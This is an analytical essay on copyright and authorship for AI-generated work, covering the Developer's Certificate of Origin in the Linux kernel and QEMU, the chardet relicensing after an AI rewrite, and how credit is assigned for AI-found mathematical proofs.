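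Fedora, a Linux distribution sponsored by Red Hat, was considering a policy on AI-assisted contributions in October 2025. In a discussion of the policy on the news site LWN, *How to check copyright?* (stefanha, 2025) argued for treating AI output like the work of a person who has seen copyrighted code and may or may not have copied it. Red Hat favours rules based on accountability. *What should an AI policy actually govern?* (Brooks, 2026) advises projects to put human responsibility ahead of bans on particular tools.

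### Whether a contributor can truthfully sign

The kernel and QEMU both make contributors sign the Developer's Certificate of Origin (DCO). They do so by adding a line to each change:

```text
invoices: flag bills that a supplier sends twice

Assisted-by: LLM
Signed-off-by: Jo Programmer <jo@example.org>
```

By signing, Jo certifies at least one of these statements, as QEMU reproduces them:

- **(a)** Jo created the contribution "in whole or in part" and has the right to submit it under the licence in the file.
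- **(b)** It is based on earlier work that, to the best of Jo's knowledge, has a suitable open-source licence which allows this.
- **(c)** Another person who certified one of these statements gave it to Jo, who has not changed it.

If an agent wrote the twelve lines and Jo submits them unedited, statement (c) is false, because the agent is not a person and cannot certify anything. The kernel's rules also forbid agents from adding the sign-off line. Statement (b) is hard to support if the earlier work is the training data, since Jo does not know what was in it. QEMU bases its ban on the difficulty of satisfying (b) and (c).

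QEMU's explanation does not discuss the remaining option, (a). If Jo had rewritten three of the lines, the words "in part" would cover the contribution. Because Jo made no edits, Jo has to say that directing an agent counts as creating the result, which is Allen's argument about his picture. A project could still reasonably read "created" more loosely than a court reads "author", because the DCO is not a copyright statute.

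Jo also needs the right to submit the code. Bonzini points out that the DCO is about this right, not creative expression. If nobody owns the twelve lines, nobody can object to the submission, so the missing copyright is not a problem here, though the licence has no effect on those lines.

The main difficulty is that the agent may have copied protected code from somebody's library, which Jo may have no right to submit. Statement (b) is limited to what Jo knows, but (a) is not, so (a) could be false even if Jo honestly believed it. Reviewing the code, as the kernel requires, helps Jo find bugs but doesn't reveal where the lines came from. Bonzini concedes in his proposal that attentiveness and oversight are impractical safeguards against copying.

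The kernel's maintainers answer that the DCO's rules have long covered contributions made with tools (Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*). One of their examples is Coccinelle, which rewrites code according to patterns a programmer supplies. But Coccinelle works on code the project already has, while a model may introduce code from elsewhere. Jo can honestly sign for a short, conventional function, but would be doing little more than guessing if she signed for 3,000 unread lines.

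### The rewriting of chardet

A project can keep generated code out and still lose its copyleft if somebody has an AI system write a replacement. This happened in March 2026 to chardet, a Python library that detects the character encoding of text.

Mark Pilgrim released chardet in 2006 as a Python version of Mozilla's character-encoding detector. He licensed it under the LGPL, a less restrictive form of the GPL that lets closed-source programs use a library but keeps modified versions of the library under copyleft. Dan Blanchard, who had handled every release since 2012, wanted a looser licence, partly because the LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library. In 2021 he wrote that there was no real way to change the licence (Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*).

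Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote version 7.0.0 of chardet, which Blanchard released under the MIT licence on 2 March 2026. He kept the library's name and public interface, so existing programs could switch without changes. chardet's *Changelog* (2026) reports that version 7.0.0 ran 41 times as fast as version 6.0.0 when compiled and correctly identified the encoding of 96.8 percent of 2,179 test files, an improvement of 2.3 percentage points.

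Two days later Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence. He wrote that modified LGPL code must stay under the LGPL, and that calling the new version a complete rewrite was irrelevant because the maintainers had had "ample exposure" to the original. He said this meant it was not a *clean-room* rewrite, in which the programmers have never seen the code they are replacing. He added that using a "fancy code generator" gave the maintainers no additional rights.

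Blanchard replied that a clean room is only a means of producing independent code. He said he had started from an empty repository, without access to the old source, and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code. Meeker's *The Chardet Controversy* reports that Blanchard's comparison tool found less than 1.3 percent structural similarity between the new code and any earlier release.

But the programmer Simon Willison noticed that Claude had looked at the LGPL source at one point. Corbet adds that Claude's training data surely included chardet, and that a low similarity score proves little. A Lisp translation of chardet would also score low, but most people would agree that it derived from the original.

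### Derivation and ownership

Pilgrim's complaint is that version 7.0.0 derives from his code. A separate question is whether anyone owns version 7.0.0. The answers combine in four ways:

| | Somebody owns the new code | Nobody owns the new code |
|---|---|---|
| **It derives from the old code** | Blanchard has to release it under the LGPL | The LGPL still covers whatever protected expression survives from the old code, and the rest is free |
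| **It does not derive from the old code** | Blanchard can choose any licence, and its terms bind users | Blanchard breaks no licence, but his own has no force |

In a Fedora discussion started by Beasley (2026), Richard Fontana of Red Hat, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, said he was not persuaded that the new version was a copy or derivative of the old one. But he found it questionable to put an MIT licence on code that was apparently almost all AI-generated. Later that month, in a comment quoted by Willison (2026), he said that as far as he knew, nobody had identified copyrightable expression that survived from earlier versions.

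Fontana's view on derivation seems right on the evidence so far. Exposure to the old code makes copying more likely, but under *Altai* an owner still has to show that the new version copied expression that survives filtration. Corbet's translation would keep the original's organisation, whereas according to the changelog, the new chardet replaced the old detectors with a twelve-stage process and preserved only the public interface. That is Blanchard's own account, and a detailed comparison could still find copied expression. After *Google v. Oracle*, copying the interface is a weak basis for a claim.

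Blanchard would find it harder to show that he owns the code. He said he had not written it by hand but was "deeply involved in designing, reviewing, and iterating on every aspect of it". On the Copyright Office's view, that would give him copyright in little beyond his own edits and perhaps the arrangement. The more he shaped the code, the stronger his claim to own it. But he had spent more than thirteen years with the old version, so his influence is also the most likely route for copying from it. If Claude made the choices, copying through him is less of a concern, but he also has less copyright to license.

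On 24 March Blanchard changed the licence again, to 0BSD, which does not require users to keep a notice, and applied it to all the earlier 7.x releases. Fontana described this as a response to his point about the MIT licence. It is a sensible solution because users have Blanchard's permission if he owns part of the code, and if he owns none, he has not imposed conditions he could not enforce. It does not resolve Pilgrim's objection, since Blanchard could not give away rights in Pilgrim's code under any licence. Nobody appears to have taken the dispute to court.

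Part of the anger was about the name. Corbet thinks far fewer people would have objected if Blanchard had published the same code as a new library called "detectchar". That would not have changed the copyright, but users would have had to choose the new library instead of receiving it as the next version of the old one.

Distributors now have to decide what to do with such rewrites. Beasley, who packages chardet for Fedora, said he could stay on version 6.0.0 for quite a while but expected more cases like this one. Fontana replied that Fedora does not usually question a project's decision to change its licence.

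Corbet warns that if an AI rewrite is enough to remove copyleft, its future looks worse, and other software licences may be in danger too. Writing a replacement used to be slow enough that most companies accepted the licence instead. Free software developers can benefit too, by having agents write replacements for closed programs, though usually without the source code to study. And if nobody owns the new chardet, Pilgrim could take it, add code of his own and publish the combination under the LGPL. His licence would cover only his additions, and everyone else could still get the rest from Blanchard.

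## Who is named as the author of a machine-made proof

Blanchard could give up his claim to the new chardet by changing its licence. A mathematician who proves a theorem has almost no such claim to give up, because copyright protects neither the theorem nor the argument. The mathematician gets credit instead, which a licence cannot transfer to someone else.

Under professional norms, credit goes to whoever found the result or a decisive part of the argument, even if a co-author wrote the whole paper. Someone who takes the argument without citing its source commits plagiarism but does not infringe copyright. Plagiarism of this kind seems to have been much of the complaint in *Ho v. Taflove* and in the Osaka case about brain waves, and the uncredited researchers lost both cases.

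Mathematicians usually list authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show how much each one contributed. This makes it hard to place an AI system that found one lemma on the author line, and harder to place one that found the whole proof.

Credit also brings responsibility for mistakes. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) lists among the field's values that specific authors "take credit for their discovery and assume responsibility for their correctness". An author whose proof has a gap must repair it or withdraw the paper. An AI system can find a proof and may be able to repair one, but it has no career at stake if the proof is wrong.

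### How people signed proofs in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI released a paper on Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, the question of how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An internal model had found the proof, and the paper listed only "OpenAI" as its author. In *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes that his co-blogger named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked its proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result and that it was wrong to single out the people involved in the final stage.

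Fortnow agreed with Bubeck about this paper. He compared it to the physics paper that confirmed the Higgs boson, which has only "ATLAS Collaboration" on the author line but names nearly three thousand people at the end. He thinks OpenAI should likewise list everyone who worked on the model if it publishes in a journal.

Anthropic has been less consistent. In August an unreleased version of Claude proved that at least 67.2 percent of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function satisfy the Riemann hypothesis, up from the previous bound of 41.6 percent. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) treats the paper containing the proof as Claude's, though an employee set the challenge and two staff mathematicians checked the paper and wrote a separate note for experts. The same month, Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in about eleven days, but Anthropic put its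 own name on the account of that work, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is credited to a person. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November in a four-page note on his own site and said he had worked with Claude. He published a formal proof of 17 million lines the same day. The Associated Press headline, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), was also about a person who had help from an AI tool. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic released another major result, on the invariant subspace problem, with Claude as the author.

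Alpöge may well have contributed more to his proof than anyone at Anthropic did to the December paper, but readers cannot tell this from the author lines. The companies also have commercial reasons for their choice of author. One commenter on Fortnow's post dismissed OpenAI's explanation as marketing before a stock market listing. That is only a suspicion, but naming "OpenAI" or "Claude" as the author, rather than a person such as Alpöge, does advertise a product.

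Most mathematicians who use AI sign their own names and mention the AI in the text. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami) found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August. Six percent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. By late November about half of new papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

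These figures count only the AI use that mathematicians disclose. The Leiden Declaration, which asks authors to include a section disclosing their tools, came out on 2 June, between the first two measurements. Some of the increase may therefore come from mathematicians who were already using AI and started to say so.

### Who can answer for a proof

The declaration grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people had signed it within weeks. Under the heading "Affirm the humanity of authorship", it says that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems".

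Publishers had already adopted a similar rule, mostly for reasons of responsibility. In January 2023 arXiv, the server where most mathematicians post papers before publication, told authors not to list AI language tools as authors and reminded them that everyone who signs a paper is responsible for all of its contents. Springer Nature, which publishes the leading journal *Inventiones Mathematicae*, adopted a similar rule for its journals that month. Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose position Fortnow quotes. COPE excludes AI tools as authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work, declare conflicts of interest, or manage copyright and licence agreements.

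COPE's reasons count against listing "Claude" as an author, but not obviously against listing "OpenAI". A company can sign a licence, declare that it sells the model the paper is about, and correct an error. The Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes much of the research in computer science, excludes both by requiring every author to be "an identifiable human being". Michael Harris, who co-wrote the declaration, points this out in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*.

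Under American copyright law, COPE's third reason holds only for papers that people wrote at least in part. A journal asks authors for a licence because printing their text without one would infringe their copyright. If an AI system wrote the text and nobody owns it, the journal can print it without a licence.

Responsibility is a better reason, though formal proofs weaken it. Lean can check the steps, but somebody still has to answer for whether the formal statement matches the problem, whether the citations are right, and whether the paper accurately describes how the proof was produced. Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, goes further and defines an author as the person who can answer for a text, whoever or whatever formulated it. On that definition, a mathematician who studied a machine's proof until she could defend every line would be its author,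 but so would a good referee, and few mathematicians would accept that.

### Accuracy about who did the work

The best argument for listing Claude as an author is that if it found the proof and wrote the paper, a human byline would credit someone with an idea they never had. Fortnow imagines writing a paper by email with a student who contributes half of it, then learning that the student had mostly been forwarding the emails to ChatGPT. He would remove the student as an author, but would feel strange calling the paper his alone.

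Crediting whoever wrote the prompt does not solve the problem. A prompt may be one sentence long, and another commenter on the post noted that, according to the unit distance paper, an AI system had also written the prompt.

Fortnow's solution depends on who has access to the model. While only OpenAI could use its internal model, he thought it right for the company to be named as an author. Once the model is on sale, it becomes a tool, and an outsider who solves an open problem with it should disclose this but need not add OpenAI as a co-author. This convention is workable, since nobody lists the makers of a computer algebra system as authors. But it does not reflect who did the work, because the engineers contributed as much to the model before its release as after it. For a system that reads papers and writes its own without prompts, Fortnow would credit the person who built it. This is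 close to the British rule in section 9(3), which treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author.

Disclosure can meet the demand for accuracy without changing who is listed as an author. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements, and begins with his own. He used a model to check facts, look for legal precedents and remind him of words, but wrote all the text himself. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, suggests sorting disclosures by function, such as searching for counterexamples, repairing a proof or drafting, and describing what the tools did without advertising a product. The Linux kernel's maintainers removed model names from their tag partly to avoid such advertising.

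A statement of who did what is more informative than an author line, because it can record that a model found the key construction and a person wrote the introduction. But credit in mathematics goes to the names at the top of the paper. Hiring committees and newspapers look there and may never read the disclosure, so an author who honestly wrote "an AI system found this proof" in the last paragraph might still get the credit.

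In Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really*, Harris writes that decisions about who counts as an author are political, and he reads the declaration's clause that way rather than as a finding about who does the work. This makes the clause easier to defend. Mathematicians can agree that a machine found a proof and still reserve authorship, a scarce reward on which people's jobs depend, for people, so a proof Claude found alone does not refute their position.

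### Earlier mathematicians and the aim of understanding

Neither kind of author line credits the people whose work the model learned from. The Leiden Declaration says that models often combine human work into results without citing it. It asks authors who use AI to actively try to find and credit that work, and to state in the paper when they cannot.

Torres (2026) reports in *No. 031* that in October 2026 Terence Tao announced a public repository where mathematicians could annotate and revise OpenAI's recent proofs, which had incomplete citations and sometimes unclear arguments. In effect, volunteers were doing the part of an author's job that OpenAI had left undone.

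Better citations would solve only part of the problem. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, observes that mathematicians cite the results a proof uses directly, but not the results behind those. If machines produce most of the new results, later papers will cite human work less and less, even if every paper follows the rules. Bachman rightly sees nothing in the declaration's recommendations that would prevent this. The same thing already happens when humans build on human work, and few papers that use calculus cite Newton. But machines would speed it up, and a mathematician might drop out of the reference lists within a few years of publishing, when she still needs the citations to get a job.

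In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) and 24 other Fields Medalists argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. They say AI companies rush to announce solutions, which leaves no time to isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work and raises serious questions of attribution and plagiarism.

The medallists' argument affects what an author line is for, though they did not propose a rule about author lines. Mathematicians have long given most of the credit for a famous problem to whoever solved it first, which made sense because nobody could solve one without understanding something new. If a machine can produce the proof before anyone understands it, being first no longer shows that understanding. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect the profession to give up its "ownership culture"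 of priority and publication records, and want hiring to depend more on talks, discussion and oral examination.

Guo proposes a harsher adjustment. When judging a paper as a human contribution, Guo would give no credit for anything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. People would still get credit for things like choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or organising a theory. This would at least remove the incentive to pass off a model's work as one's own. But it makes the value of a person's work depend on the tools available at the time, so a student could get no credit for a lemma that took a year to prove because a model released the month before can prove it in an hour.

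Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will seem weaker over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that mathematicians already accept proofs no individual can fully absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages. Understanding a machine's proof may also take many people, and he does not think that is necessarily a defect. But the comparison supports the medallists more than he acknowledges, because each part of the classification had an author who understood it and could explain it to others, and a proof from a model may start out with no such person.

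Students at Caltech ran into both worries when they planned a "Mathathon", where teams would use AI to attack open problems with computing credits from Anthropic and OpenAI. Signatories of an open letter feared that "AI companies will take credit for the effort of talented undergrads". According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, both companies left the project, and the organisers changed the goal to finding new proofs of old results. Such proofs bring little credit for being first, and much of their value lies in making a long, obscure argument easier to follow.

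### Claude's paper on invariant subspaces

Anthropic's paper of 2 December 2026 tests these positions well because the company plainly credited a machine. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, contrasts the paper's five pages with a century of research.

The problem concerns operators on Hilbert spaces. A Hilbert space extends ordinary space to infinitely many dimensions but keeps its lengths and angles, and an operator is a rule for moving the points of a space. If you turn a globe, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an *invariant subspace* of that rotation. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on the standard infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators with no such subspace, but in a wider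 class of spaces where angles may not be defined. Claude built such an operator on Hilbert space, so the answer is no.

Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), an independent check of the Lean files, reports that Anthropic credits the paper and the formal proof to an internal research model. The company's researchers read the paper, confirmed it and improved its presentation. Other employees had built the model, and somebody presumably gave it the problem. None of them found the argument, so by the ordinary norms of mathematics no one at Anthropic can claim credit for the theorem.

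The auditors rebuilt the proof, ran it through three separate checkers, and confirmed that the Lean statement concerns Hilbert spaces, so readers don't have to rely on the company's claim that the theorem is true. The theorem contradicts two separate preprints from 2023, in which Enflo and Charles Neville each claimed that every such operator has an invariant subspace. Each preprint has a named human author who took responsibility for the argument, which tells readers whom to ask about the mistake but did not prevent it.

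### Who could own the five pages

Only the wording of the paper could have an owner, and who that is depends on who wrote which sentences.

| Part | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem and the construction | Nobody | Nobody |
| Sentences Claude wrote | Probably nobody | Perhaps Anthropic, under section 9(3) |
| Sentences the researchers rewrote themselves | Anthropic, as their employer, if they are creative enough | Anthropic, on much the same condition |
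| The 3,753 lines of Lean | Probably nobody, except for any creative parts that people wrote | Perhaps Anthropic, for what little is not mathematics |

"Improved presentation" could mean that a researcher rewrote the introduction to explain why the problem matters, in which case that passage has a human author. It could also mean that she told Claude to make the introduction clearer, in which case the U.S. Copyright Office would say that she supplied only an idea. Even if she rewrote the introduction herself, copyright protects little in five pages of definitions, formulas and short deductive steps, as with the lecture-note version of Euclid's proof.

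Anthropic's decision to credit Claude does not put it in the position of Stephen Thaler, who named a machine as the only author on his copyright application, because an author line is not a registration form. Anthropic could still register its researchers' revisions and disclaim the rest. But the line is a public statement that Claude wrote the paper, and anyone Anthropic sued would quote it. Anthropic would then have to show which sentences its researchers wrote or revised. OpenAI concedes less by signing a paper with its own name, because American law can treat a company as the legal author of what its employees write, but such a claim still requires human writing.

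The same statement helps Anthropic in Britain, where section 9(3) applies only if a work has no human author, because Claude's name is evidence that the paper has none. It is also easier to decide who made the arrangements than with the invoice program, because Anthropic built the model and its own staff ran it. The company would still have to explain how a machine's text can be original. And if its researchers had improved the paper enough to give it a human author, which would help Anthropic in an American court, a strict British court might leave Claude's sentences unprotected.

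The British statute also presumes that a person named as author on published copies is the author, until someone proves otherwise. Claude is not a person in law, so Anthropic cannot rely on this presumption when the author line names Claude. The statute's right to be named as author does not cover computer-generated works, so British copyright law would not require anyone who reprinted the paper to mention Claude.

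Anthropic released the material under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so it does not appear to want to stop people from copying any of it. The licence's conditions would bind American users only for the parts that people wrote.

The mathematician Cătălin Badea published a self-contained explanation of the construction in December and did not need even that permission to do so. If Badea wrote it without AI, Badea holds the clearest copyright in any account of the theorem, despite not having discovered the theorem.

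The author line matters much more for credit. Journal review of Anthropic's paper was still pending in early December, and a journal that follows COPE could not publish it under Claude's name. The researchers who checked it could sign instead, but they would then appear to have found an argument they only confirmed. Anthropic could sign as a company, which would satisfy COPE's stated reasons for its rule, but readers would learn less about who found the proof. It would be better to name the people who answer for the paper and state next to their names that Claude found the argument. Alphabetical author lines have no place for such a statement, but a journal could add one.

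Anthropic can also do without a journal, since Lean has checked the proof and Badea has explained it, but an academic mathematician usually needs one because her next job may depend on where she publishes and whose names are on the paper. Those who study the new operator will also need a name for it. Harris quotes Michel Foucault's remark that in mathematics an author has become little more than a way of naming theorems. Badea's title calls the result "the coupled-block construction" and names neither Claude nor Anthropic.
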